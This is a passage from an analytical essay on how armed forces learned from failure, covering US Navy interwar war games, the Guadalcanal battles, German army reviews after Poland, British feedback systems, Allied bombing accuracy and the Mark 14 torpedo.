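The games also depended on a forecast that aircraft would improve. In the 1920s, van Tol notes, bombs could not sink large warships, and naval aircraft could not have carried heavier bombs. Friedman (2017), in *Winning a Future War*, found that the rules of the games greatly reduced some of the limits of existing aircraft so that players could get a sense of what might be possible in a few years. Many officers in the fleet therefore thought the results artificial, or even rigged in favour of impractical technology. Their complaint was reasonable, but the forecast was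 fairly safe because it did not specify when aircraft would improve or by how much, and the finding about pulses would hold for a wide range of aircraft.

Friedman, who examined all the surviving games of the college's senior course, credits them with much more. Players lost aircraft at a very high rate, and before the war the Navy set up programmes to train enough pilots to replace such losses, which Japan did not do. Players also often lost the use of their flight decks. The first rules assumed that a damaged carrier had to return to a shipyard and miss the rest of the campaign, so the Navy looked for decks that a crew could repair quickly. Friedman argues that without such decks the United States would have had no working carrier in the Pacific at vital periods in 1942 and 1943.

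### Reeves and the Langley

Captain Joseph Reeves took the senior course at Newport in 1923, then headed the tactics department and supervised the games of 1924 and 1925. In 1925 he went to sea to test what he had learned. Murray and van Tol say he commanded the Langley, but according to Sea History (2022) he commanded the battle fleet's aircraft squadrons, and the ship had its own captain. He gathered his aviators in San Diego and gave a speech they came to call the "1001 Questions". He told them he did not know the answers either, and that "we must become a school before we can become an air force."

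The main obstacle was landing. If the crew had to clear the whole deck for each landing, the other aircraft had to wait in the air, and the ship could operate only as many as it could recover before they ran out of fuel. Reeves found that aircraft did not need the whole deck to land, as Defense Media Network explains, so his crews could leave aircraft parked at the front while others landed behind them. Cables stretched across the deck caught each incoming plane, and a crash barrier protected the parked ones if the cables failed.

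Reeves and the ship's executive officer, John Towers, also divided the deck crew into teams, each with one job and its own colour, as Naval Gazing (2025) describes. A man in green freed the plane from the cable, and handlers in blue pushed it forward as a man in yellow directed them. A team in purple refuelled it, mechanics in brown prepared it for its next flight, and an engineer in white checked their work. Carriers still use the system.

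Historians give different figures for the result. Murray, following the political scientist Stephen Rosen, writes that in one year Reeves raised the number of aircraft the Langley could operate in simulated combat from 14 to 48. Sea History describes a slower rise, starting with a ship meant for no more than a dozen aircraft. In August 1926 the crew handled 127 flights in one day in rough weather, but the same planes flew repeatedly. Reeves set out to operate 42 aircraft only after a refit that followed a fire in December 1927, and in May 1928 the ship launched 35 in a mock raid on Hawaii. The two accounts may be counting different things. It seems safest to say that the number roughly tripled in two or three years, and that better methods were not the only cause, since the refit also gave the ship a larger flight deck.

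It was still a remarkable gain from a slow, converted coal ship. The naval historian David Hobbs, quoted in Sea History, wrote that no British carrier came near the record of 127 until well into the Second World War, though most were bigger and better designed. Reeves set the record partly by risking his aircrews' lives. According to Friedman, three American carriers operated as many aircraft as four Japanese ones at the Battle of Midway in June 1942.

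### The Fleet Problems

The Navy tested its ideas at full scale in annual exercises called Fleet Problems, in which most of the fleet divided into opposing sides and fought a mock campaign. The Navy held 21 of them between 1923 and 1940 and cancelled the next because of the war, according to The Tides of History's *Book Review* (2020) of Albert Nofi's history of the exercises.

By the mid-1920s the games and the exercises formed a feedback loop. Officers at Newport tried ideas in games and wrote the promising ones into the plan for the next exercise. Many of the exercise umpires, who ruled on which ships had sunk, were instructors from the college, and they afterwards used what they had seen to change the rules and the next year's games. Hone says that Admiral Robert Coontz, as head of the Navy, tied this cycle to war planning, so that the games and exercises addressed the same problems as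 the plans for a war with Japan.

In the ninth Fleet Problem, in early 1929, the new carrier Saratoga left the attacking fleet, approached the Panama Canal on its own and launched a strike that surprised the defenders. All the senior officers then met to review the exercise. The commander of the Saratoga's force said that as the Navy learned more about carriers, it would come to accept Reeves's plan for "a very powerful and mobile force" built around one. This kind of openness was normal. According to an article from the Marine Corps Association, participants in the landing exercises of the 1930s harshly criticized them and sent the reports throughout the service, even when admirals had made the mistakes.

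The Navy's use of the results was less impressive. Jones (2026) points out in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* that the official reports on the 1929 attack were cautious and dwelt on operational shortcomings. The reports were just as cautious about the Lexington's successful mock air attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932, nearly ten years before Japan's real one. Ernest King commanded the Lexington in the early 1930s and used the exercises to show that carriers could operate independently. But in 1939, as an admiral, he issued guidance warning against using carriers for sustained strikes.

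The college was also losing influence. Friedman dates its peak to 1930–34, when a former president of the college ran the Navy for most of that period. After he retired, the Navy moved the college out of the office of the Chief of Naval Operations and into its school system. The shipbuilding programme of 1939–40 favoured battleships. Jones defends the senior officers on the grounds that they had little money and only fragmentary evidence about a future war. This defence is fair for 1929, when a carrier's aircraft could not yet do much damage to a battleship, but less fair for 1939.

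### Five night battles off Guadalcanal

On 7 August 1942, US Marines landed on Guadalcanal, an island in the Solomons where Japan was building an airfield. King, by then in command of the whole Navy, had pressed for the landing with few ships and thin supplies. Hone argues that he did so partly because he trusted his officers to learn faster than the Japanese. (Hone bases this mostly on King's career, and King also had an ordinary military reason, which was to seize the initiative after Midway.)

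The next night, Japanese ships slipped past the Allied warships guarding the landing force near Savo Island and sank four heavy cruisers. Murray blames the defeat on overconfidence, since American officers had underestimated the Japanese navy, partly out of racial prejudice. Four more big night battles, mostly between gun-armed ships, followed before the end of November. They tested the Navy's general ability to learn more than its knowledge of carriers.

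| Battle in 1942 | What the American commander tried | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Savo Island, 8–9 August | The established night formation | Four heavy cruisers lost |
| Cape Esperance, 11–12 October | Norman Scott drilled his ships in a short line of cruisers with destroyers at both ends | Two Japanese ships sunk and the rest driven off |
| First Guadalcanal, 12–13 November | Daniel Callaghan used Scott's line but had no time to drill it | A confused close-range fight in which Callaghan died, but the airfield survived |
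| Second Guadalcanal, 14–15 November | Willis Lee sent destroyers ahead of his two battleships | The destroyers overwhelmed and one battleship crippled, but the other sank a Japanese battleship |
| Tassafaronga, 30 November | Thomas Kinkaid planned a destroyer torpedo attack with cruisers firing from a distance, and Carleton Wright took over before he could use it | Wright hesitated, and Japanese torpedoes crippled his cruisers |

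The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Surface Lessons of Guadalcanal* calls the series "a sharp tutorial in night surface combat". Hone argues that each battle was also an experiment, because the Navy gave its commanders only general guidelines and expected them to devise tactics for their own ships. Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet from Pearl Harbor, and his staff read the reports and looked for what the experiments had in common. In Hone's account, this was a two-level learning system in which commanders at sea tried different things and a headquarters picked out what worked and spread it.

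Results did not improve steadily over the battles, since the last was a bad defeat. A good plan was also easily lost when the officer who wrote it left, as Kinkaid's was. But the staff at Pearl Harbor found two faults that recurred across the battles. Commanders were going into battle with ships that had never trained together. Captains had plenty of information from radar and other sources but could not make sense of it quickly enough while fighting their ships.

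In November 1942, to solve the information problem, Nimitz ordered every ship to set up a Combat Information Center, where a team would combine reports from radar, radio and lookouts into one picture for the captain. Officers on carriers had been experimenting with something similar since 1941. Nimitz told the ships what the center had to do but not how to organise it, so crews tried different arrangements at the same time and compared them.

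A good approach came from the destroyer Fletcher, the last ship in Callaghan's line. Its second-in-command, Joseph Wylie, had stood at the edge of the radar room during the battle, watched the screens and told the captain and the weapons officers what he saw. Nimitz and his destroyer commander brought Wylie to Pearl Harbor to help write formal procedures, and by late 1943 he was running a school in the combat zone. That November, Admiral Stanton Merrill used combat information centers to coordinate a dispersed force and won the Battle of Empress Augusta Bay.

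The problem of untrained groups took longer to solve. *U.S. Navy Surface Battle Doctrine and Victory in the Pacific* (Hone, 2009) describes how the fleet first sent out bulletins and confidential letters on particular topics, which piled up until they repeated and contradicted one another. In April 1943 Nimitz appointed a board to revise one set of instructions. The board went beyond its orders and wrote a new manual, PAC-10, which the fleet issued in June. Every ship now used the same basic tactics, so ships could join a new group at short notice and fight without lengthy instructions.

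### How fast the Navy learned

Scott won with a new formation nine weeks after Savo Island. The Navy ordered the information centers about three months after the defeat and issued the manual about ten months after it. In August 1943, a year after Savo, American destroyers won a clear night victory in Vella Gulf with tactics that Captain Arleigh Burke had worked out in conferences with his captains, much as Sims had done 30 years before. The Pentagon took nearly four years just to decide on MRAPs. The Navy's task was easier, because it was mostly changing tactics and the organisation of its ships and did not have to buy a fleet of vehicles. It was also under attack, so nobody could easily deny that something was wrong.

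Jones gives a less flattering account of the carriers. In the autumn of 1942 they operated alone or in loose pairs, with improvised communications and unreliable control of their fighters. Japan sank the Wasp and the Hornet and badly damaged the Enterprise, whose captain reported that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine." In March 1943 King's staff published bulletins analysing the battles of August to October, but that spring the Navy still had no definitive guidance on how several carriers should sail and fight together. Jones finds no strong evidence that the Navy as a central organisation responded quickly and systematically to the setbacks of early 1942. He credits individual admirals who wrote memos and pushed for changes.

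Hone and Jones disagree less than they seem to. The system Hone describes relies on individuals to try things, and he also says that the fleet's first attempts to spread the lessons failed. They differ mainly over how much the pre-war Navy had prepared to learn during a war. It had trained officers to experiment and to criticise one another, which probably explains why so many proposed changes in 1942. But it had no reliable way to collect the lessons of a battle and send them to every ship, and had to invent one during the war, so spreading the lessons was the slowest step.

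It is also hard to say how much better the Americans were at learning than the Japanese. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Learning War* criticizes Hone's book on the subject for using few Japanese sources and leaving out the Atlantic, where the same navy was fighting submarines. By mid-1943 the United States also had better radar and many more ships, and no one can cleanly separate their effect from that of better tactics.

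### What made the learning possible

From the early 1920s the Navy knew that its most likely opponent was Japan and that they would fight in the Pacific. Chester Nimitz wrote in his 1923 thesis at Newport that the fleet would need to refuel at sea or seize bases as it moved west, and 20 years later he commanded that advance. The First World War had also shown roughly which technologies would matter. The officers at Newport could therefore study the same problem for two decades, with different ships and aircraft each time, and their findings accumulated.

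The games were cheap, which mattered because Congress gave the Navy little money. A player could lose five carriers in an afternoon and try again with a different plan. Murray doubts that anyone has ever used low-cost resources more impressively than Sims did in his games and Reeves did in his experiments.

Teaching also helped an officer's career. Raymond Spruance, who became one of the leading admirals of the Pacific war, served twice on the college's faculty. By June 1941, according to the Marine Corps Association, 83 of the Navy's 84 admirals had graduated from the college. Professors there told Murray around 2002 that in the previous 40 years only one officer had taught at the college before becoming an admiral. Officers who flew could also advance, because a 1925 law reserved the command of carriers for aviators. Such promotion paths are central to Rosen's theory of how armed forces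 change in peacetime. Admiral William Moffett ran the Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933, long enough to protect people like Reeves.

The fleet had time to practise. StrategyPage's *Book Review* notes that it had few demanding deployments overseas, that promotion was slow and that people stayed in their jobs. But Murray blames slow promotion for holding back talented Army officers in the same years. The Navy also faced pressure from Billy Mitchell, an Army general who was telling the public and Congress that aircraft had made battleships obsolete. Van Tol thinks this pushed the Navy to get its ideas working at sea by the mid-1920s.

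Britain's experience shows how easily the US effort could have gone differently. The Royal Navy led the world in carriers at the end of the First World War, but the government had moved its aviators into the new Royal Air Force, where careers depended on believing in strategic bombing. The navy lost the officers who might have run the experiments, and it had no equivalent of the Newport games. It also could not afford to replace its early carriers, whose small size limited the experiments it could run. Van Tol argues that this left the navy stuck learning the wrong lessons from unsuitable ships.

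### What the exercises missed

Before World War II the Navy worked out in detail how a large fleet would fight a big battle, but it neglected the tactics of small groups and left them to individual commanders. This worked in peacetime, when a commander had months to train the same ships, but failed at Guadalcanal, where most of the fighting fell to small groups that had come together days before. Nimitz was therefore too generous when he said after the war that the Navy had foreseen everything in the Pacific except the kamikazes, the Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed into ships.

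Friedman found only small-scale submarine attacks on Japanese merchant shipping in the games, though American submarines later waged a huge campaign against it. He suggests that players assumed Britain and other neutral powers would be present in the Far East and would object. Games in 1921 had shown that the fleet would need to refuel and resupply at sea, but for most of the interwar period the Navy lacked the money to work out how. The exercises also did not reveal that American torpedoes were faulty.

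The most important gap for carriers was in how to use several together. For much of the period the Navy had only two large ones, the Lexington and the Saratoga, and it usually put them on opposite sides in the Fleet Problems. Keeping carriers apart also made sense before radar, because the best defence was to stay hidden. But a shortage of ships does not explain why van Tol found no record of games on the subject at Newport in the 1930s, since the 1923 game had given Blue five carriers. He finds this absence puzzling, especially because Reeves commanded the whole fleet in the mid-1930s and could presumably have ordered such games.

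The Navy solved the problem only in 1943 and 1944, when it had enough carriers to group several in one formation, with radar and fighters to protect them all. By then it was also revising the main lesson of 1923. According to Jones, its carriers had enough planes in the raids of early 1944 to keep a continuous flow over the target instead of sending them in separate pulses.

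## How armies used reports of their own failures

The US Navy had to work out, in the middle of a war, how to collect and spread the lessons of battle. The German army entered the Second World War with a system for doing this, which it had begun to build after losing the First. It used the system even when it won, and responded to its quick victory over Poland by retraining its troops in the autumn of 1939.

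### Seeckt's 57 committees

The peace treaty of 1919 limited Germany to an army of 100,000, with no tanks or aircraft. General Hans von Seeckt, who led that army until 1926, wanted to record what officers had learned in the war while they still remembered it. Skinner (2006), in *Transformation of the German Reichsheer*, describes the order he issued in December 1919. It set up committees on everything from air power to river crossings, seven of them on leadership alone, and Seeckt picked many of the heads for their expertise. There were 57 committees in all. According to Murray, he asked them for short studies that answered four questions:

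- What situations came up in the war that nobody had considered beforehand?
- How well did the army's pre-war views deal with them?
- What new guidelines had come from using new weapons?
- Which new problems still had no solution?

The last question let a committee report a problem without having to invent an answer. The British army did not set up such a committee until 1932, and when its findings upset the head of the army, he had the criticism softened until it hardly mattered.

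Seeckt's staff wrote the findings into a new manual, which the army issued in September 1921. One committee had looked at why German offensives in the west failed and found that attackers could break through the front, but could not bring up guns and supplies before the defenders sent reserves by rail. The staff therefore emphasised movement and told junior leaders to make quick decisions on the spot. The manual described an army with tanks and aircraft, although the treaty banned both.

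The army then tested its ideas in exercises, including one with motor vehicles in the Harz mountains. Murray dates this exercise to 1922, but Seeckt's report is dated 8 January of that year, so it may have been held in 1921. Seeckt approved of the exercise but wrote that much about the tactical use of vehicles was still unclear. He ordered every staff to study the report and told commanders to run more trials. In 1932 and 1933 three generals rewrote the doctrine as *Truppenführung* ("Troop Leadership"), which guided the army throughout the Second World War.

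Historians disagree about how much the German army questioned itself after its defeat in 1918. 1914-1918-online's *Seeckt, Hans Johannes Friedrich Leopold von* calls Seeckt a major contributor to the mobile doctrines of the Second World War. Vardi (2008), in *The Enigma of German Operational Theory*, argues that he mostly restored old doctrines. In her view, German officers never challenged the beliefs that had led to the defeat, above all that an army should win by encircling and destroying its enemy in a decisive battle. The 1921 manual repeated this belief, and Seeckt gave little thought to the economy or to cooperation with civilian leaders.

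Even the work of historians who admire the committees supports Vardi's criticism. Skinner reports that the committee on offensive strategy found no major fault with that strategy. Murray says that the Germans had no interest in the war's strategic lessons. Seeckt asked questions that invited criticism of how the army had fought, but none about why Germany had lost.

### What units reported from Poland

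Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939 and destroyed an army of over a million men in about five weeks. The victory was weaker evidence of German skill than it looked. *Digests and Lessons of Recent Military Operations*, an American military study, attributes much of the victory to Germany's overwhelming superiority in numbers and equipment. The historian Geoffrey Wawro, interviewed for *The fall of Poland*, says the Poles also had to keep part of their army watching the Soviet border.

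On 7 October the army high command asked all units to report on their experiences. It issued a training order on 13 October, before all the reports had arrived, and its preliminary findings two days later. It concluded that the campaign had "fully confirmed our tactical principles", but that the troops had often failed to apply them. Commanders at the front had exaggerated their losses and the enemy's strength. Infantry, tanks and artillery had worked together badly. Troops who switched from attack to defence had formed a single line when doctrine called for positions in depth. Troops had also grown careless about camouflage because German aircraft controlled the sky, and the high command warned that such carelessness could be disastrous against Britain or France.

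Individual units were just as frank. The 8th Infantry Division praised German tactics but reported that its men fought poorly at night and in forests, and tended to stop and shoot when they should have manoeuvred. The Twelfth Army reported that long marches had badly exhausted battalions of reservists. General Heinz Guderian, who commanded an armoured corps, later described going to the front on 9 September to find out why an attack had not started. He found his leading companies changing places as if on parade, and nobody knew about the order to attack or where the enemy was.

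Murray says that in the German army, the higher the headquarters, the more dissatisfied it was, whereas in many organisations bad news gets milder as it moves up. He found the same pattern in the reports on the occupation of Austria in 1938. But his examples from Poland do not clearly show this pattern. Guderian's corps reported that its troops had met pre-war expectations. The Twelfth Army, a higher headquarters than any corps or division, called cooperation between infantry and artillery outstanding, although many others had complained about it.

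The high command may also have had a motive for being critical, because Hitler wanted to attack in the west that autumn and generals who thought the army was not ready needed evidence. Murray's examples still show that criticism reached the top, and he found little sign that commanders feared that reporting faults would hurt their careers. The army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, also introduced monthly reports on how ready each division and corps was to fight, because the high command had overestimated its troops in 1918.

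### Retraining before May 1940

The high command ordered new training less than two weeks after the campaign. It planned the training in detail, down to 12-day courses for company and platoon commanders, and asked for reports on the courses to check their quality. It sent most of the infantry school's instructors to units on the Western Front and replaced them with soldiers who had recently been in action.

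The 208th Infantry Division, which had formed just before the war, started with two weeks of individual training. It then spent a week training squads, a week training platoons, and three weeks training larger units. Its men sometimes trained for 16 hours a day, six or seven days a week. In February many untrained replacements had arrived, so the division stopped large exercises and returned to basic training. A month later it was training battalions and regiments again.

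Murray's account lets readers follow several faults from the reports to the eve of the attack on France, which began on 10 May 1940.

| Fault in Poland | What the army did | Result before the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Light divisions", which mixed cavalry with motorised troops, performed badly | Turned them into armoured divisions | Done over the winter |
| Reservists lacked stamina and training | Trained them hard and removed the weakest | The 208th reported in March that its new men were ready |
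| Infantry often failed to press home attacks | Practised attacks in units of increasing size | General Fedor von Bock still saw too much caution in late April |
| Junior leaders fell short of the army's standards | Sent them on special courses | The 44th Division still found them slow to take the initiative on 20 April |
| German aircraft bombed German troops on the move | Tested direct contact between tanks and aircraft in late April | Not solved |

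The air force also reviewed its performance, but it was slow to solve the last problem. In Poland, German aircraft attacked a battalion of the 10th Panzer Division for several hours, killing 13 soldiers and badly wounding 25, although the men were using the agreed recognition signals. The army suggested giving existing liaison officers control over air support, but one of the air force's main commands objected that those officers lacked the necessary communications. The two services did not run joint trials until a few weeks before the attack on France, too late to equip the teams they needed. During that campaign, German aircraft bombed Guderian's own headquarters. The air force assigned liaison officers directly to armoured divisions only after the campaign. Each service could correct its own training in months, but this fault, which they had to correct together, lasted through a second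 campaign.

The army was also lucky to have any time to retrain. Its generals objected to an autumn attack, but Hitler postponed it only when severe winter weather forced him to. In better weather, the army might have invaded France with many of the faults it had just listed.

Murray believes that retraining left the German army far better prepared than its opponents. That is plausible, but his evidence is mostly orders, schedules and the units' own reports. It shows that the army took its faults seriously, but not how much of the later victory came from correcting them. He calls Bock's worries about caution groundless because the attack succeeded, but it could have succeeded for other reasons.

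### The French army in 1940

France could also have learned from the campaign in Poland. French observers there sent warnings, but according to Murray the French high command seems to have dismissed the German victory as largely the result of Polish incompetence.

French doctrine came from the end of the First World War, when French generals fought cautiously after years of terrible losses and won. Between the wars they developed this caution into the "methodical battle". Senior commanders planned an attack in stages. The infantry advanced to a set line behind heavy artillery fire, then waited while the guns moved forward. The method made sense against an enemy in fixed positions, but it gave junior officers little freedom to respond to the unexpected. They had to report it and wait for orders. Skinner adds that the French army discouraged junior officers from thinking critically about its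 doctrine, which made it harder for anyone to point out this weakness beforehand.

The delay mattered at Sedan, where German infantry crossed the river Meuse on the afternoon of 13 May, before their tanks could follow. The French had infantry and tanks in reserve nearby, but the general in charge spent much of the night trying to get written orders, and his units moved slowly along crowded roads. They attacked the next morning, when German tanks were arriving, and lost. The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, also had no radio at his headquarters near Paris, and orders could be out of date by the time they reached the front.

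Some historians put more weight on chance and on both sides' plans. In *Success of the German Army*, Wawro calls the German victory "almost accidental". The general staff had first planned a sweep through the Netherlands and Belgium, much like the German attack of 1914. This plan would have sent the German army into the main French and British forces. The Germans did not move their main attack south to the Ardennes forest until early 1940.

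Gamelin's plan made that attack much more dangerous. He sent his best forces north into Belgium, along with an army he could have kept in reserve, so he had little left to stop a breakthrough at Sedan. Bock's army group then attacked the Allies in Belgium so hard that they could not pull back in time.

The Germans were also lucky in smaller ways. Murray thinks that another crossing of the Meuse, at Dinant, might have failed if General Erwin Rommel had not stepped in himself. Some of the leading armoured units nearly ran out of fuel and kept going only because they found French petrol stations intact. In a 2002 lecture, Murray cited the Meuse breakthrough as an event that historians explain too neatly, because they work backwards from the result and leave out the accidents.

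The French plan and command system are hard to separate because each made the other's faults worse. The French could have survived some slow decisions if they had kept a large reserve near Sedan, and they might have moved troops back from Belgium in time if they had decided faster. In Michael Howard's terms, they were too badly wrong to recover at the speed they worked.

### How the British army came to notice its failures

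Hunzeker and Harkness argue in *Detecting the Need for Change* that an army's first step in adapting is to detect that it is failing, and that this is often hard. Most research on how armies adapt assumes that they know when they are failing. Soldiers at the front see failures most directly, but they have little time to work out whether a tactic was bad or something else went wrong. Commanders receive more reports than they can absorb, many of which contradict one another.

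Hunzeker and Harkness therefore think an army needs an institutionalised feedback loop, in which analysts sort through reports from the front and pass the important findings to the senior commanders running the fighting. Sending every report to everyone can bury the useful ones, and AI incident reviews face the same risk. They expect analysts to do best when the group includes specialists and people from the front line, and when its members can criticise commanders without being punished, as US naval officers could after their exercises.

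This theory came from a small British campaign against insurgents in the Southern Cameroons in 1960 and 1961. One battalion had an intelligence team that included experts on political violence and often visited the companies in the field. The team sent out short reports every two weeks, and commanders wrote comments on almost every surviving copy.

The battalion identified three main problems. Its raids on insurgent camps mostly moved the fighters elsewhere, and it had too few translators to question prisoners before their information went out of date. Its soldiers also could not legally shoot unless someone fired at them first, so they could not take the insurgents by surprise. But the battalion was unable to correct these problems. The government in London chose to withdraw rather than send more troops, and by then the insurgents had grown stronger.

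To test the theory, Hunzeker and Harkness compared the British army on the Western Front before and after February 1917. From 1915 its infantry usually attacked in long lines after a heavy bombardment. On the first day of the Battle of the Somme in 1916, it suffered nearly 58,000 casualties. Headquarters mainly concluded that it needed to plan even more carefully. Some units were trying more flexible tactics, but headquarters had no good way to compare the results.

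The British army had started the war with fewer than 450 staff officers, compared with 3,000 in the German army, and then grew from six divisions to 70 in little over two years. Its divisions used different reporting forms. Headquarters stopped sending senior staff officers on tours at the front because too many were being killed. London sent out pamphlets of lessons from October 1914, but these mostly passed on ideas that seemed to have worked, with little analysis.

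In February 1917 headquarters created a Training Branch to collect and assess lessons. The branch brought staff officers together with commanders who had recent combat experience, and it openly discussed faults in British methods in its manuals. Headquarters also told every platoon to train with the full range of infantry weapons, which made platoons less dependent on artillery. Hunzeker and Harkness conclude that the branch was an important reason British tactics improved, though not the only one.

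Some historians think the army's main problem was a shortage of guns and shells. Hunzeker and Harkness reply that France had more artillery at the start and still could not break through. Their reply shows that more guns were not enough, but not how much the feedback loop added.

The Training Branch may have done more to spread the new tactics than to detect the need for them. The instructions for platoons came out in the same month that the branch began work, so someone must have recognised the problem earlier. The spread was also uneven. In March 1918, more than a year later, most of the British Third Army had adopted defence in depth, but the neighbouring Fifth Army had largely failed to. According to Murray, the Fifth Army's men were packed into the forward trenches when the German bombardment began, and it lost much of its infantry within hours.

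The study gives good reasons for having people sort reports, but only modest evidence of how much difference this makes. Both cases are British, and the theory came from one of them. The German review of 1939 offers some further support. General staff officers sorted the reports, soldiers with combat experience taught in the schools, and commanders could criticise their own units and others.

### What the German army failed to learn

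The German army was much worse at learning about supply, intelligence and strategy. Its units had nearly run out of fuel in France, even though the country was full of petrol stations, yet the army soon began planning to invade the Soviet Union, where there would be little fuel to capture. The planners were not worried when early war games showed that the army could supply its forces only as far as Kiev, Smolensk and Estonia.

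Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Less than two weeks later, Franz Halder, the chief of the army general staff, wrote in his diary that it was probably no overstatement to call the campaign won. Little more than a month later, he wrote that the Germans had expected to face about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Murray finds that German intelligence kept underestimating the Soviet Union for the rest of the war. The Germans also refused to believe that Britain could read their Enigma codes, although the British had broken German naval codes in the First World War. They blamed human leaks and cut their staffs, which left fewer people to discover the real cause.

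A false account of the First World War may have contributed to Germany's worst mistakes in the Second. Many German officers believed that their army had not really lost the first war, and that Jews and communists at home had betrayed it. In this account, the American troops who arrived in 1918 had little effect. When Hitler declared war on the United States in December 1941, no senior commander suggested that it might be a bad idea. The army could review a failed attack honestly because it accepted that the attack had failed, but it had never accepted that it was defeated in 1918.

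Learning better from its failures would not have improved the German army's aims. Its leaders welcomed Hitler's decision to fight a racial and ideological war against the Soviet Union. *The Long Fight* (Mozingo, 2017) recommends some German methods to the US Army but counts the German army's war crimes as part of its record. The skills the army had improved after invading Poland helped it quickly conquer territory where the Nazi regime murdered millions of people.

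## Bombing theory, torpedoes and tank reform that failed in war

American and British forces also entered the Second World War with serious mistakes in their plans and equipment, some of which they kept through years of bad results. US airmen had a theory of bombing that they could not fully test in peacetime. The US Navy had a torpedo that it could have tested properly but didn't. The British army tested its new tank forces and watched them lose, but still cut back the infantry and artillery that the tanks turned out to need.

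### Bombers without escorts

The US Army Air Corps, the predecessor of the US Air Force, developed its bombing theory at the Air Corps Tactical School. The school taught that bombers flying high in daylight could hit selected factories accurately, and that destroying the right ones would cripple the enemy's "industrial web". It expected no serious air defence and assumed the enemy could not adapt.

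Murray finds that the airmen, unlike the Navy, which planned for war with Japan, had no particular enemy in mind. Most of them thought past wars were irrelevant and expected technology to solve any problem soon. Their aircraft also couldn't reach Germany or Japan. The airmen therefore imagined a generic opponent and modeled its industry on the American economy. Germany's economy had different weaknesses, and this mismatch badly hurt the bombing campaign of 1943.

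Like the Naval War College, the school had talented teachers, many of whom became wartime commanders. But the Navy could test its ideas in exercises against an opposing fleet at sea, whereas nobody could rehearse the collapse of an industrial economy. Murray calls the airmen's theories "largely unprovable" before combat. That is true of their claim about factories but less true of their claim about air defence, because the Air Corps could send fighters up against bombers and count the interceptions. Such results went out of date quickly, though. In the early 1930s the newest American bombers could outrun most American fighters, but by 1940 fighters were much faster and radar could guide them.

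The American airmen did not fight in Europe until 1942, so they had a chance to learn from other people's losses. In the Battle of Britain in 1940, British fighters shot down so many German bombers that Germany switched mainly to night raids. In Murray's view, the battle confirmed that an air force must control the air before it can do much else, and that finding targets, hitting them and judging the damage are all very uncertain. But American doctrine had become dogma by then, and the airmen decided that these lessons did not apply to them. They had some reason to, since German bombers carried fewer guns and flew lower than the American B-17. The battle did not prove that B-17s would fail, but it did show that a defender could find bombers and meet them with large numbers of fighters, which the theory had ruled out.

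On 17 August 1943, 376 B-17s flew deep into Germany, beyond the range of their escorts, to attack ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt and an aircraft factory at Regensburg. Sixty did not return. At that loss rate, a crew had about a one-in-three chance of surviving six raids, and a tour of duty was 25 missions. But commanders could blame the weather, because fog had ruined a plan to split the German fighters by striking both places at once. Gunners also claimed to have shot down 288 German fighters, many times the real number, which made German losses seem heavy too.

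On 14 October, 291 bombers set out for Schweinfurt, and again 60 failed to return. The Americans then stopped sending bombers that deep into Germany without escorts until long-range fighters arrived in large numbers in early 1944. Murray adds that the school's doctrine played a significant part in destroying the German war economy once commanders adapted it to real conditions. The theory was partly right, which probably made its worst assumption harder to give up.

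### The Butt Report

Before the war, Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) planned to bomb specific military and industrial targets, and in its manual it rejected indiscriminate bombing. In 1940, heavy losses by day drove its Bomber Command to attack at night. Wakelam (2011), in *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*, quotes the command's own warning of 10 April 1940 that an average crew could not be relied on to find a target at night except in the very best visibility, even if the target was on a coast or a large river. Days later, the Air Ministry told the command to concentrate on night raids anyway.

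For the next year, the command relied on its crews' reports after each raid. These seemed encouraging, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. But bombers had begun to carry cameras that photographed the ground as they released their bombs, and Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, asked a young economist on his staff, David Bensusan-Butt, to check the reports against the photographs. Butt examined 650 photographs from 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July 1941 and worked out how many of the aircraft that had supposedly attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

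| Aircraft recorded as attacking | Share within five miles of the target |
| --- | --- |
| All | 1 in 3 |
| Over French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Over Germany | 1 in 4 |
| Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area | 1 in 10 |
| At full moon | 2 in 5 |
| At new moon | 1 in 15 |

This was a generous test, because a circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly 79 square miles. The table also leaves out crews who never claimed to have attacked. Of all the bombers that set out, only about one in five got within five miles of the target. Churchill wrote to the head of the RAF that it was "an awful thought" that perhaps three-quarters of the bombs went astray. Later studies found that 49 percent of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

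Butt finished on 18 August, less than four weeks after the last raid he studied. The command had known for 16 months that most crews would probably miss, but nobody had measured by how much before his report. Murray and Barry Watts cite the RAF's failure to face this problem as an example of how peacetime carelessness about evidence can continue into war.

Correcting the problem took much longer than measuring it. At about the time of the report, Bomber Command set up a section of scientists to get more bombs on target for each aircraft lost. Wakelam shows that senior officers welcomed the scientists' advice, even when they had not asked for it. In July 1942, the scientists reviewed 12 attacks on Essen and found that crews were more likely to press on to a heavily defended target if the bombing was already concentrated there. They recommended sending selected crews first to mark the target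 with flares and special bombs. Arthur Harris, who had taken over the command in February, sent the report to his groups in August. Early in 1943, the scientists were still reporting that even expert crews sometimes missed. Gee, a new radio navigation aid, had not solved the problem either. According to the Government of Canada's history of its air force, even a perfect reading could only place a bomber within a diamond three to four miles long.

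In February 1942 the Air Ministry also told the command to attack the morale of the German population, especially industrial workers, partly, according to Wakelam, because targets were hard to find. A city is easier to hit than a factory, so the new aim made the same bombing look more accurate. It also made success much harder to check. War on the Rocks notes that nobody quite knew what damaging German morale meant or how it would help win the war. British morale had seemed to rise under German bombing. Allied bombing of German cities killed hundreds of thousands of civilians.

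### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the standard torpedo of American submarines when the Pacific war began. Its secret magnetic exploder was supposed to sense a steel ship overhead and set off the warhead under the keel, where it would do the most damage. If the torpedo hit the side of the ship instead, a firing pin would set off the warhead.

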